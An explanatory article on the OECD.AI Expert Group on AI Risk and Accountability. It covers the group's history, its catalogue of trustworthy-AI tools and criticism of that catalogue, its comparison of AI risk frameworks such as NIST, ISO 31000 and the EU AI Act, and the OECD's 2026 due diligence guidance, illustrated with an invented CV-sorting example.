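# The OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability: comparing risk frameworks and guiding company due diligence

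## 2019 to 2023: where the expert group came from, what it was asked to do, and the first comparison of tools

The OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability has more than 100 members from governments, companies, trade unions and civil society. It advises the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, on how those who build or use artificial intelligence should manage the risks and answer for the harm. Its advice goes to the OECD Working Party on AI Governance, the government delegates who oversee the organisation's AI policy work. The group compares frameworks written by others and helps write guidance, but it cannot make or enforce rules, and companies and regulators do not have to act on its comparisons or guidance.

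The group started from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, usually known as the OECD AI Principles, which ministers adopted in May 2019 and revised in May 2024. An OECD Recommendation has no legal force, but governments that adhere to one make a political commitment, and other members expect them to do their best to follow it.

The text has five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations for governments. The most relevant principle here is accountability, which says that those who play an active part in building, deploying or operating an AI system should answer for its proper functioning, according to their role and the context. They should keep enough records of data, processes and decisions for someone to work out later why the system produced a given output. They should also manage risk at every phase of the AI system lifecycle,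 which runs from planning and data collection through model building and testing to deployment, monitoring and eventually retirement. Work often returns to earlier phases. The 2019 version covered traceability and risk management under a different principle, on robustness, security and safety, and the OECD moved them to accountability in 2024.

Risk management is much older than AI. An organisation works out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, reduces the risks it can, and keeps checking. Many bodies have written instructions for doing this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies, offers voluntary guidelines for managing risk of any kind. The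 EU AI Act, by contrast, is binding law, passed by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU in 2024.

A firm that sells the same recruitment software in Texas and Belgium may have reason to follow all of these. Interoperability is the degree to which the firm's work under one framework counts towards another. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Risk & Accountability* page argues for it mostly on grounds of cost, saying that incompatible frameworks make trustworthy AI more complex and expensive to put into practice, and therefore less effective and harder to enforce.

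### From drafting principles to comparing frameworks

The expert group grew out of an earlier one, which the OECD's committee on digital policy agreed to form in May 2018 to scope out principles for AI. More than 50 people joined, and they met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD's list of participants includes officials from some two dozen governments, staff of IBM, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI, union advisers and privacy campaigners. Nozha Boujemaa, then a research director at the French computer science institute INRIA, co-moderated the subgroup on the AI system lifecycle and now co-chairs the Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability. Another participant, Pam Dixon, founder of the non-profit research group World Privacy Forum, later co-wrote the best-known criticism of the OECD's collection of tools.

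In February 2020 the OECD launched a website for AI policy, OECD.AI, and with it an informal Network of Experts. A working group within that network worked on putting the Principles into practice. Two years later the digital policy committee created the Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO). The 2018 drafting group had used the same abbreviation, which can confuse readers of the older documents.

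Wyckoff (2022), in *OECD work to operationalise trustworthy AI*, described the arrangement in March 2022. An Expert Group on AI Classification & Risk, an Expert Group on AI Tools & Accountability, and a task force on computing power supported the Working Party. The Global Partnership on AI, since integrated with the OECD's AI work, was still listed separately. The slides also contain an early sketch of a common risk process to run at each stage of the lifecycle: define, assess, mitigate, monitor, assure. The two OECD reports of 2023 reworked that sketch.

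The present group's name combines the second halves of those 2022 titles, and its remit combines the earlier groups' agendas, so it was probably formed by merging them. It had its new name by December 2023, when the World Privacy Forum described its own deputy director, Kate Kaye, as a contributor to the Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability.

The foreword to the OECD's *Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2021) credits the report to the Network's working group on implementing trustworthy AI, whose co-chairs came from the US State Department, Microsoft and IBM. The OECD's later web pages credit the report's scheme to the group on Tools & Accountability. Presumably the working group changed its name. Either way, the present expert group inherited the 2021 report rather than writing it, though some people, including Boujemaa, served in both groups.

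The group's page lists three co-chairs: Boujemaa, listed as global vice-president for digital ethics and responsible AI at IKEA; Sebastian Hallensleben, head of digitalisation and AI at VDE, a German association for electrical and information technologies; and Andrea Renda, a senior research fellow at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank. All three posts are at European organisations, while the frameworks the group compares come from several continents.

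### The five-step work plan

The same page has a work plan, and it is specific enough to hold the group to:

1. Map the main standards and frameworks for AI design, impact assessment and risk management onto a common outline that the OECD had published in its first 2023 report. The OECD names ISO, NIST, the EU, the European standards bodies, the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the engineers' association IEEE as sources.
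2. Go one level down and compare concepts and terminology, look for gaps, and propose shared terms where that would help.
3. Translate the analysis into good practice on due diligence, meaning the process by which a company finds, prevents, reduces and accounts for harm in its own operations and its business relationships.
4. Study how well certification schemes line up with the OECD's standards on AI and on responsible business conduct.
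5. Build an interactive online tool with which organisations can compare the frameworks and find their way to methods for identifying, assessing, treating and governing risk.

The first two steps are desk research that a competent team can finish from the documents. The third is harder, because a purchasing manager can't work out what to ask a supplier from a table of overlapping clauses. By the time the OECD published its later page *AI Risk & Accountability*, the third step had become the group's main practical task, and it led to the February 2026 guidance for companies. The fourth step matters because most buyers would encounter this work only through a certificate.

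The plan's five steps do not include finding out whether organisations use the results, or whether those that do cause less harm. This is a real omission because following the group's output is entirely voluntary, and it was already present in the work the group inherited.

### The 2021 framework for comparing tools

Companies, governments and unions had been producing software, checklists and courses to make AI more trustworthy, but nobody could easily find these tools or tell them apart. *Tools for Trustworthy AI*, published in June 2021, was written to address this problem.

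The working group began with a survey in June 2020 and received 75 submissions, 51% of them from the private sector. Each expert reviewed a random batch of six to eight, excluding any from their own organisation, for a total of 254 reviews. The reviewers repeatedly found the submissions too different to compare. Some were tools that another organisation could use, such as a toolkit for checking bias, while others only described an AI system used to detect fraud or disease. The working group set these descriptions aside as "use cases" and built its framework around the tools.

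The comparison sorted the tools into three types. Technical tools address properties of the system itself, such as bias, explainability or resistance to attack, and are mostly software, documentation formats and technical standards. Many of those submitted came from large firms such as IBM, Google and Microsoft. Procedural tools address how an organisation runs its AI work. Their makers were more varied and included the German Trade Union Confederation, which had guidelines for introducing AI in workplaces, and Denmark, which had a self-test for companies with six questions on bias and six on transparency. Educational tools teach groups such as the general public (Finland's free online course "Elements of AI") and small businesses (a Danish game about dilemmas in the use of data).

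The framework describes each tool within those types along seven dimensions. IBM's AI Fairness 360, a free software package in both the 2021 report and the database that followed, shows how they work. The entries for its adoption potential and incentives are inferences from the kind of software it is.

| Dimension | What it records | AI Fairness 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Name, link, summary | Software to detect and reduce unwanted bias in datasets and machine learning models |
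| Origin | Maker, sector, country, date | IBM, private sector, United States |
| Categorisation | Type of approach and of tool | Technical; software toolkit |
| Scope | Users, policy areas, lifecycle stages | Developers and data scientists; finance, staffing, healthcare and education; the whole lifecycle, by its own description |
| Alignment | Relevance to the OECD AI Principles and the EU's requirements for trustworthy AI | Chiefly fairness |
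| Adoption potential | Maturity, upkeep, licence, resources needed | Open source; needs programming skill and suitable data |
| Implementation incentives | Expected benefits, any enforcement | Less biased results; nothing obliges anyone to use it |

A compliance officer could learn a good deal from such a row, for instance that the package is free but can't be used without a programmer. The row doesn't show whether the package's roughly 70 fairness metrics and 10 bias-reducing algorithms work as intended. The working group wrote that the framework does not assess the quality or completeness of any tool. The fields that come closest to doing so are maturity and expected benefits. In the report's seven worked examples, representatives of the organisations that had made the tools classified them, and the submitters supplied their own estimates of cost and expertise.

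To remedy this, the authors planned to add case studies at a later stage from organisations that had used the tools, covering the actual costs and benefits, strengths and weaknesses, and risks.

### The Catalogue of Tools and Metrics

The database became the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a free website. Its partners include NIST, the European Commission, the UK government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. The expert group contributed the catalogue's design, as the three types and most of the taxonomy come from the 2021 framework by the group's predecessor. The OECD Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, runs the catalogue day to day.

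Anyone can submit an entry, including people with no connection to the tool. The Secretariat vets submissions for accuracy and objectivity. Twice a year it encourages organisations to update their entries, and an entry not updated for two years is supposed to be removed.

A program also collects AI projects from GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, if they are among the most popular under a given AI principle. The OECD's page gives the cutoff as the top 10% in one place and the top 1% in another. ChatGPT then fills in fields such as the relevant principle, the lifecycle stage and the intended users, and the labels are then reviewed. Popularity is easy to count, but developers star and copy code for many reasons, and a fairness library may be widely copied just because it is old.

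The Catalogue's labels are also used in research. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (2026) uses the Catalogue's categories to map which ethical aims have many tools and which have few. It does not independently recode the tools, so any mistake in the labels carries over into its findings.

The Catalogue lists metrics separately from tools. A tool is anything a person can use to put the Principles into practice, from a program to a training course. A metric measures one property of a system as a number, usually with a formula. One example is "demographic disparity", which measures whether a group makes up a larger share of the rejected cases in a dataset than of the accepted ones. A tool can contain many metrics, and AI Fairness 360 has dozens. The Catalogue also includes use cases, in which users describe how a tool worked for them.

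In 2023, Kaye and Dixon ranked the Catalogue among the largest collections of its kind, and it has kept growing. In September 2024 the AI Standards Hub, a British project, began adding published AI standards, as Khullar announced in *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*. The first 20 entries on the OECD's listing in late August 2026 had all been added since 3 June, eight of them on 3 June itself, and more tools were added on 19 October.

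Some of the new entries do not fit the 2021 definition of a tool well. The August listing includes an auditing framework for testing AI systems with hostile prompts, which clearly fits. It also includes Amazon Nova Premier, which is an AI model, and FlowMS, which analyses meter readings to spot wasted water in Amazon's buildings. FlowMS applies AI to a particular problem, and the working group had removed such applications from its sample so that the remaining entries would be comparable.

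### Criticism of the listed tools

The OECD's statements about how it checks the tools in its Catalogue appear to conflict, which makes it hard to judge how much a listing is worth. On the submission form, the OECD promises to vet each tool before publication, but the disclaimer at the foot of the Catalogue's pages describes the tools as "not vetted or endorsed" by the OECD or its members. In its fuller disclosures, the OECD adds that it does not independently verify submissions. These statements are consistent if vetting means reading the description and not testing the product, but a hurried buyer will not work that out, and vendors have little reason to explain it. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, announced the acceptance of several of its products under the heading "approved tools".

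The most detailed criticism came from within the OECD's circle, in *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), which examined 18 AI governance tools that governments and international bodies had published or promoted. Seven of the tools, or more than 38%, mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three methods that researchers have shown to be unreliable for some uses. At least 12 items in the OECD Catalogue did the same.

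One of the three is the four-fifths rule, a US guideline from 1978 for spotting discrimination in hiring. An investigator divides the selection rate of one group by that of the most successful group:

impact ratio = (selection rate of the group) ÷ (highest selection rate of any group)

A ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose an employer hires 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women. The ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.30, or 0.70, which is below the threshold. But with ten applicants of each sex, hiring three men and two women gives 0.67, and hiring one more woman would raise the ratio to 1. For reasons like this, US officials treat the rule as a first check, and the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission warned in 2023 against relying on it alone. Programmers have nonetheless built the 80% threshold into general fairness software, which people use outside hiring and outside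 the United States.

The other two methods, SHAP and LIME, are popular ways to explain what an AI model has done. SHAP uses a method from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the input features. LIME builds a simple model that imitates the complicated one for cases close to the one being explained. Andrews summarised the objection to both in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, saying that they typically account for one decision at a time and can mislead when people use them to explain a complex model as a whole.

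AI Fairness 360 is also affected, because it includes an algorithm called the Disparate Impact Remover. VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* relayed the World Privacy Forum's finding that scholars had sharply criticized the research behind that algorithm. Kaye told Hendrix (2024), in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, that the algorithm builds on the 80% rule, and that Singapore's government had at some point incorporated it into its own testing software, AI Verify. If so, a rule of thumb for American employers became part of an Asian government's test of AI fairness in general, by way of an IBM code library, and comparing tools on the seven dimensions would not have revealed this.

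An item counted if it mentioned SHAP, so a guide that explains the method's limits would count alongside one that recommends it blindly. The 12 items, or 15 by Andrews's count, are also weak evidence of the quality of the Catalogue as a whole. But Kaye and Dixon did establish that contested methods were entering a collection that governments consult, with no check in place to catch them. They argued that whoever publishes such a collection is a gatekeeper, with a duty to see to documentation, user feedback and conflicts of interest.

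Karine Perset, whom Andrews describes as leading the OECD's working party on AI governance, agreed with the concerns. She said that the OECD could not vet every tool and did not endorse or recommend those it listed, but that it was working on a way for people to report problems with particular entries. Dixon took the OECD's willingness to cooperate as a good sign. SHAP and LIME were still on the list of metrics in late 2025. Both have legitimate uses, so keeping them is defensible provided that the entries describe those uses.

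The lack of validation extends beyond the OECD, whose catalogue can only list checks that someone has done. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 226 tools from the research literature and found that only 36.3% came with any evidence that their makers had checked their usability or effectiveness, even though a hypothetical case study counted as evidence. Most of the tools served designers and developers at the data and modelling stages. Far fewer served an organisation's leaders or the people affected by its systems.

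It could, however, collect experience, and the 2021 working group had planned the case studies for that purpose. The OECD's *IBM AI Fairness 360* page has a space for them. Although the package is among the best-known fairness tools, the space contains only a notice that there are no use cases yet and an invitation to submit one.

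## 2023: four steps of risk management and the comparison of frameworks

The Catalogue lists many tools but gives companies little advice on which to use first or what to do with the results. The OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI*, published on 23 February 2023, arranges risk management in four successive steps: define, assess, treat and govern. The OECD drew these steps from existing documents, mainly NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO 31000 and its own Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct. The Guidance advises companies in any industry on how to avoid harming people and the environment.

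In November 2023 the OECD used the four steps to compare the main risk frameworks and concluded that they all follow much the same process. This is the expert group's central claim, and it is largely right about the order of the work, but it leaves more questions open than a company with several frameworks to satisfy would hope.

### The four steps

In the define step, the team establishes what the system is for, where it will operate, who is involved, whom it affects and which of the OECD AI Principles are at stake. The team also sets the criteria for judging later whether a risk is too high.

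Assessing risk means looking for problems, analysing how they could arise, and estimating how likely and how serious the harm would be. The OECD asks for this at the individual, aggregate and societal levels, because small risks can add up to a larger one.

To treat is to cease, prevent or mitigate the harm, with an effort in proportion to its likelihood and scope.

The "govern" step is much broader. It includes building a culture of risk management, monitoring and reviewing the process, keeping documents, and communicating and consulting about the results. An organisation carries out this step continuously, alongside the other three.

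The OECD expects all four steps at every stage of the AI system lifecycle, with the findings of each step feeding into the others. *OECD.AI work promoting interoperability of AI risk management frameworks*, by the OECD analyst Caira (2023), divides building and running a system into six stages. That makes 24 combinations of step and stage, and data collectors, modellers, system integrators and operators are each responsible for some of them. A single risk assessment before launch therefore falls well short of what the OECD expects.

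### A CV-sorting system

The February report belonged to an OECD programme on AI and work that the German labour ministry supports, and hiring is a good test of its steps. The OECD's *Using AI in the Workplace* (2024) names sifting CVs among the tasks for which employers are beginning to use AI. Imagine a retailer that receives 20,000 applications a year and buys software to rank them, so that its recruiters read only the top 8,000. (The retailer and its figures are invented.)

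**Define.** At the planning stage the retailer writes down which jobs the software covers and whether a person ever sees the other 12,000 CVs. It can use the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, which Caira linked to the lifecycle, to find further questions, such as how autonomously the system acts, where its data came from, and whether applicants can opt out or seek redress. The retailer should also decide at this stage how many wrongful rejections it would tolerate, because after seeing the test results it will be tempted to pick a standard that the software already meets.

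**Assess.** At the data stage the team learns that the vendor trained the model on the retailer's past hires, so the model may have picked up old habits. At the validation stage it runs a test. Suppose 6,000 applicants are qualified and the software leaves out 300 of them, or 5%. That may look tolerable until the team splits the figure:

- Of 5,000 qualified applicants with an unbroken work history, the software leaves out 150, or 3%.
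- Of 1,000 qualified applicants who took a career break, it also leaves out 150, or 15%.

Looking at the aggregate level shows a risk that no single employer would notice. Suppose a qualified applicant with a career break applies to ten retailers, each with a 15% chance of wrongly rejecting the CV. If the retailers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject it is about six in a billion (0.15 to the tenth power). If all ten use the same purchased software and it scores the CV the same way each time, the chance is 15%.

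**Treat.** The retailer can abandon the software, have the vendor remove whatever penalises career breaks, or ask recruiters to read some of the rejected CVs. A random sample of 500 from the 12,000 rejected CVs would include those of only about a dozen of the 300 wrongly rejected people, so sampling is a good way to keep measuring the problem but would catch few of the wrongful rejections.

**Govern.** Someone needs the authority to switch the software off. The retailer also keeps the test results, gives applicants a way to complain, and repeats the test after deployment, particularly when it starts recruiting for different jobs. If a new pattern of rejections appears, the team revisits its original definitions.

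Treating the risk brings the OECD's own principles into conflict. Even without fields for career breaks or sex, a model can infer a career break from the dates on a CV, and it may infer the applicant's sex too. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019) had pointed out that the only way to detect such proxies is to collect the sensitive data, which then needs protection against misuse. It also described a "data-privacy paradox", in which more training data can make predictions more accurate and reduce bias from skewed samples, but also expose more people to a loss of privacy. The retailer could ask applicants to give their sex and ethnicity voluntarily and use the answers only for testing, but it would still hold data that it would otherwise not have.

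Explainability can also conflict with accuracy. A points system with ten factors lets a rejected applicant see what went wrong. A larger model might rank candidates better, but nobody could tell the applicant why they were rejected. The team should first check that this trade-off exists, since simple models sometimes do just as well. In the four steps, the team sets its criteria under define, measures the drawbacks of each option under assess, chooses under treat and records its reasons under govern. The steps don't rank the principles, so two retailers could follow them and buy different software.

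### The same work under other names

The glossary in the OECD's 2026 guidance for companies matches many of these terms to those in other frameworks. The table applies the comparison to the retailer and adds Article 9 of the EU AI Act, which requires a risk management system for AI that the law classes as high-risk, including software for filtering job applications.

| OECD step | For the CV sorter | NIST | ISO 31000 | EU AI Act, Article 9 |
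|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define | State the purpose, the people affected and the tolerable error | Map | Scope, context and criteria | No separate step; analysis starts from the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse |
| Assess | Measure wrongful rejections, overall and by group | Measure | Risk assessment | Identify, analyse, estimate and evaluate risks |
| Treat | Remove the penalty for career breaks | Manage | Risk treatment | Adopt targeted risk management measures |
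| Govern | Name who is in charge, keep records, retest, hear complaints | Govern | Leadership; monitoring and review; recording; consultation | Document, maintain and regularly review the system; Article 17 adds quality management |

Some terms have different meanings in different documents. In the OECD's due diligence guidance, "identify" means surveying the whole business for areas where risks are likely, which corresponds to the "define" step. In ISO 31000, risk identification is part of assessment. NIST's "manage" roughly means treatment, but ISO uses "risk management" for the entire process.

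The frameworks also draw the boundaries between steps differently. The OECD includes ranking risks by urgency in assessment, while NIST puts it under "manage". The OECD's glossary places NIST's monitoring under governance in one entry and under "manage" in another. Both are defensible, because NIST calls for monitoring in both places. A consultant copying evidence from one template to another will spend a good deal of time on these differences, but they don't undermine the OECD's conclusion.

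### What the comparison found

The OECD set out that conclusion in November 2023 in *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management*. The paper carried out the first part of the work plan, mapping frameworks onto the four steps of risk management and then comparing their concepts and terms. The frameworks included ISO 31000, the NIST framework, the OECD's due diligence guidance and the EU AI Act, which was still a draft. Two others came from engineering. ISO/IEC Guide 51 advises people who write safety standards, and IEEE 7000 sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design.

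The OECD found that the frameworks differ in some elements but all follow a "similar and sometimes functionally equivalent" process. Caira had presented the same pattern in July, adding that most of the differences were in the govern step.

Part of this agreement follows from the method. The OECD had distilled its four steps from the NIST framework, ISO 31000 and its own due diligence guidance, so those three could be expected to fit. They are also not fully independent of one another, since NIST took its approach to risk from ISO 31000. Agreement was also expected before the comparison was made. *AI risk management evolves, now it has to interoperate*, in Biometric Update, quoted the OECD's Karine Perset telling a Council of Europe webinar in early 2023, "We're very much going in the same direction."

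The engineering standards and the AI Act are better evidence. Their drafters had other purposes, such as safe products or enforceable law, and still arrived at a similar sequence. The finding is therefore more than an artefact, but it may not be surprising, since a sensible method would probably have to look for risks before treating them.

Governance is hard to compare across frameworks partly because the step is so broad. The OECD put culture, monitoring, record-keeping, communication and consultation under one heading, so frameworks can match at the top level while their detailed provisions differ considerably. ISO 31000 makes monitoring and review a distinct step. In the AI Act, a company has to look beyond Article 9 to the separate article on quality management. IEEE 7000 assigns roles within a design project, which is very different from asking a board to change how a company operates.

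These differences in governance reflect differences in audience and scope. ISO 31000 is for any organisation facing any kind of risk. NIST's framework is for those who design, develop, deploy or use AI. The OECD's due diligence guidance covers a company's suppliers and customers as well as its own operations. Article 9 binds the provider of a high-risk system, usually the vendor. The retailer in the example would normally be a "deployer", which has fewer duties, including following the instructions, assigning human oversight and monitoring the system in use.

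Lawyers who advise companies tend to present the frameworks as complementary. *Global AI Governance* (2025), an overview by the law firm Bradley, pairs statements of values from the OECD and UNESCO with more technical standards from NIST, ISO and IEEE for putting such values into practice. If the frameworks are complementary, a company that picks one because the OECD found them all similar will probably miss something that another covers.

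### What counts as a risk

The frameworks differ most sharply on the thing that all of them are supposed to manage.

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the effect can be good or bad. NIST takes the same approach and describes risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The AI Act counts only harm, defining risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The OECD's standards for business focus on the likelihood of adverse impacts on people, the environment and society that a company causes, contributes to or is directly linked to through its business relationships.

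Suppose the retailer's software saves €300,000 a year in recruiters' time and the expected cost of complaints and lawsuits is €40,000. If the retailer's objectives are speed and economy, an assessment in the style of ISO 31000 could record a net gain of €260,000. It would count the 300 people wrongly rejected only to the extent that they complained. Under the AI Act's definition, the savings do not count as part of the risk, and the vendor has to consider how the software affects applicants' rights. Under the OECD's business standards, the retailer would also consider, for instance, how the vendor treats the workers who labelled its training data.

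This is the least charitable reading of ISO 31000, because an organisation can adopt fair treatment of applicants as one of its objectives. Another ISO standard, ISO/IEC 23894, encourages it to consider doing so. According to the OECD's online description, that standard applies ISO 31000 to AI and has annexes listing common AI-related objectives and sources of risk. NIST asks organisations to map impacts on individuals, groups and society. A conscientious retailer could reach the same result under any of these frameworks, but ISO 31000 largely leaves that choice to the retailer.

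The difference also affects treatment. Under NIST's framework, a company can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. The retailer could transfer its risk by having the vendor agree to pay for any lawsuits, which would reduce the retailer's exposure but not help the rejected applicants. The OECD expects a company to cease, prevent or mitigate the harm itself, and to help remedy any harm it caused or contributed to.

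### Thresholds, duties and legal force

Caira's slides used a definition of interoperability from data privacy, where it means that different legal regimes can work together to let data cross borders "while ensuring the consistent protection of these data". By analogy, risk frameworks would have to fit together and also protect people to a consistent standard. The 2023 comparison is evidence that they fit together, but it provides much less evidence of consistent protection, which depends on matters the four steps leave open.

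One of them is the threshold for acceptable risk, which NIST does not prescribe. The AI Act requires that the risk left after treatment be acceptable, and that providers test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, but Article 9 does not set the numbers. One vendor could decide that leaving out 15% of qualified people with career breaks is unacceptable, and another could sell the same product with a warning in the manual. The choice of metric is just as open, so a company can complete the assess step with the four-fifths rule, which Kaye and Dixon found spreading well beyond its original use.

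The frameworks differ even more in legal force. NIST's is voluntary unless another law or a contract makes it compulsory. Under the AI Act, a provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the Act as passed in 2024, most of those duties, including those for recruitment software, were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the recruitment duties to December 2027 at the latest, mainly because the supporting standards were late.

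The EU has left the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write those standards, as Tech Policy Press' *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* explains. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) lists a European edition of ISO's guidance on AI risk, identical to the international text. A company can't assume from the European label that following this guidance meets Article 9, because the Act presumes compliance only for standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, and only for the requirements they cover.

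Civil society groups have objected most to the gaps in remedy. OECD Watch, a network of such groups that monitors the OECD's standards for business, welcomed parts of the 2026 guidance. But in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, it complained that the OECD only implies that other AI standards and laws have gaps, particularly on remedy and on engaging with the people affected. It wanted the OECD to spell out those gaps and urge a return to the OECD's own six-step approach to due diligence.

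The objection applies more strongly to the 2023 outline. The OECD's due diligence process has six parts, and the last is to provide or cooperate in remedy where appropriate. The four-step outline defines treatment as ceasing, preventing or mitigating harm and does not mention remedy. For the retailer, remedy would mean finding the 300 people and rereading their applications, since a better model or a better policy for next year would not help them.

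### The case for a common outline

The outline is still useful, because much of the work of following several frameworks is gathering facts, and the same facts can be used for each. The vendor needs only one set of records covering the software's purpose, the origins of its training data, its errors by group and any complaints. It can cite those records for NIST's map and measure functions, for ISO 31000 and for Article 9. Judgements are harder to reuse. A decision that a risk is acceptable because the savings exceed the expected cost of lawsuits is no use to a regulator concerned with applicants' rights. A vendor would therefore get the most out of the OECD's work by keeping its measurements separate from its judgements.

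The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, supports the OECD's cost argument in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The saving probably matters most to small vendors, which can't afford a team for each framework.

The OECD has already had clear success with one common term, its definition of an AI system. According to the OECD's glossary, the EU AI Act, the NIST framework, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations' guide all adopt the definition, refer to it or depart from it only slightly. A vendor that has worked out whether its product counts as AI under one of them will seldom have to start again under another.

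The definition works because lawmakers could copy it into their texts almost word for word. They can't do that with a four-step outline, and a company still has to know which clauses of one document correspond to which clauses of another. The OECD's 2026 guidance includes cross-reference tables that list Articles 9.1 to 9.3 and 17.1 of the AI Act alongside parts of the NIST framework and IEEE 7000. A compliance officer can use the tables to find related clauses, but an auditor, a regulator or a court still has to decide whether evidence gathered for one clause satisfies another.

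## 2024 to 2026: from comparing frameworks to due diligence guidance for companies

Matching clauses across frameworks mostly helps a company with its own conduct, but much of the harm connected with AI happens at its suppliers or customers. In the glossary to its 2026 guidance, the OECD says the key difference between due diligence and the risk management in most AI frameworks is that due diligence covers these business relationships.

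The OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct, which date from 1976, are governments' recommendations to companies on human rights, labour, the environment, bribery and consumer protection. When governments updated them in 2023, they asked companies to carry out due diligence on harm related to science, technology and innovation, including AI. In May 2024, ministers told the OECD's digital policy committee to produce more practical guidance on the AI Principles.

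The *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* was meant both to compare risk frameworks and to guide company due diligence. According to its foreword, the Working Party on AI Governance and the Working Party on Responsible Business Conduct oversaw the project together, and the text is based on the expert group's work. The two working parties' parent committees approved it on 26 January 2026, and the OECD published it on 19 February, in the week of the AI Impact Summit in India. Its six-step process comes from work on responsible business conduct, and many of its examples come from AI risk frameworks.

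*The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* (Abelson and Bijelic, 2026) reports that all OECD members, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance. It remains voluntary for companies, and the OECD warns them not to treat it as a blueprint for complying with the law.

### Three groups of companies

The OECD divides the guidance's audience into three groups by activity. Group 1 supplies the inputs: data, labelling, code, computing power, chips and money. Group 2 designs, builds, tests, deploys or operates AI systems. Group 3 uses them, and can include any bank, manufacturer or shop. In the hiring example, the labelling firm is in Group 1, the vendor in Group 2 and the retailer in Group 3. A cloud provider that also trains its own models belongs to at least two groups.

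Most of the practical examples are for Group 2. The OECD gives users more latitude by letting them weigh AI risks against every other risk in their business. A clothing retailer, for example, might reasonably address conditions in its garment factories before its CV-sorting software. The OECD also expects small firms to carry out due diligence, but in proportion to their size and the severity of the harm, and encourages them to share the cost through industry schemes.

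### The six steps

The OECD expects companies to work on these steps at the same time and to keep repeating them:

1. **Embed.** The company adopts a policy, makes senior managers responsible for it, sets thresholds for low, medium and high risk, and tells its business partners what it expects of them.
2. **Identify and assess.** It surveys its AI systems broadly, then studies the most worrying ones in depth. A short questionnaire for every new system can sort the routine cases from the rest.
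3. **Cease, prevent and mitigate.** It stops activities that cause harm and reduces the risk of further harm. Depending on the case, this could mean cleaning the data, restricting who can use the system, releasing it gradually or shutting it down.
4. **Track.** It checks whether these measures worked, both internally and at its business partners, for instance through outside audits.
5. **Communicate.** It publishes the main risks it found, how it ranked them and what it did about them, but may hold back commercially sensitive details.
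6. **Remedy.** If it caused or contributed to harm, it tries to put people back where they would have been otherwise. Compensation, medical care, an apology or a commitment to change its practices may also be appropriate.

The second step warns companies to make sure that the tools they use to measure or reduce risk have been tested and proven useful, advice that would have helped with the OECD's own Catalogue of tools.

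### Which harm comes first

A company that can't address every harm at once ranks them by likelihood and severity. The OECD divides severity into scale, scope and irremediability. Scale is how serious the harm is, and it is high when an AI system helps decide the length of prison sentences. Scope is the harm's reach, as when biased recommendations in a welfare system cause thousands of families to lose their aid. Irremediability is how hard the harm is to put right, and the OECD's example is a chatbot that recommends self-harm to a user.

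There is no formula for combining these factors. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot has 100,000 users, of whom 20,000 see violent content in a year and one receives advice to self-harm. A company would deal with the violent content first if it counted incidents, but with the self-harm advice first if it gave more weight to irreversible harm. The OECD expects the company to monitor both and respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time. The main safeguard against a self-serving choice is that the company should consult the people affected and explain its criteria.

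The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, with which the OECD aligns its standards, give companies a clearer order, starting with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible. A chatbot company that followed them would have trouble justifying ranking harms by the number of incidents alone.

### Cause, contribute or directly linked

What a company has to do about a harm depends on its part in it. The OECD explains the three possibilities through invented companies.

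Company V trains a generative model on its users' private data without properly telling them, and the model leaks some of the data in its outputs. V is causing the harm, so it must stop and provide a remedy.

Company X sells software that monitors workers through cameras, emails and the programs they use. The software can flag fatigue, aggression or frequent negative remarks about the employer. One customer, Company A, has reportedly been fined for union-busting and for monitoring workers without their consent. Company A uses the software in a warehouse and draws on its results when dismissing workers it believes are organising a union.

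The OECD considers that X is contributing to the harm because it designed a product whose intended use was likely to hurt people, gave it too few safeguards and sold it to a customer with a bad record. X must therefore end its own contribution, help to remedy its share of the damage, and use its leverage over A to reduce the remaining risk. Software companies can have a lot of leverage even after a sale, since they can withhold updates and support or stop running the servers. A developer that has released a model for anyone to download usually can't do these things.

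The OECD reaches a different conclusion in a variation where X gives an academic institution access to the same system for a productivity study, and the institution also secretly uses it to monitor its own staff. The OECD finds that X did not substantially facilitate the harm, because the stated use was harmless and nothing marked the customer as high-risk. X is probably still directly linked to the harm, since it involves X's product and customer, although the OECD does not discuss this. Sellers therefore have good reason to check their customers, but checks will miss an employer with no record of misconduct.

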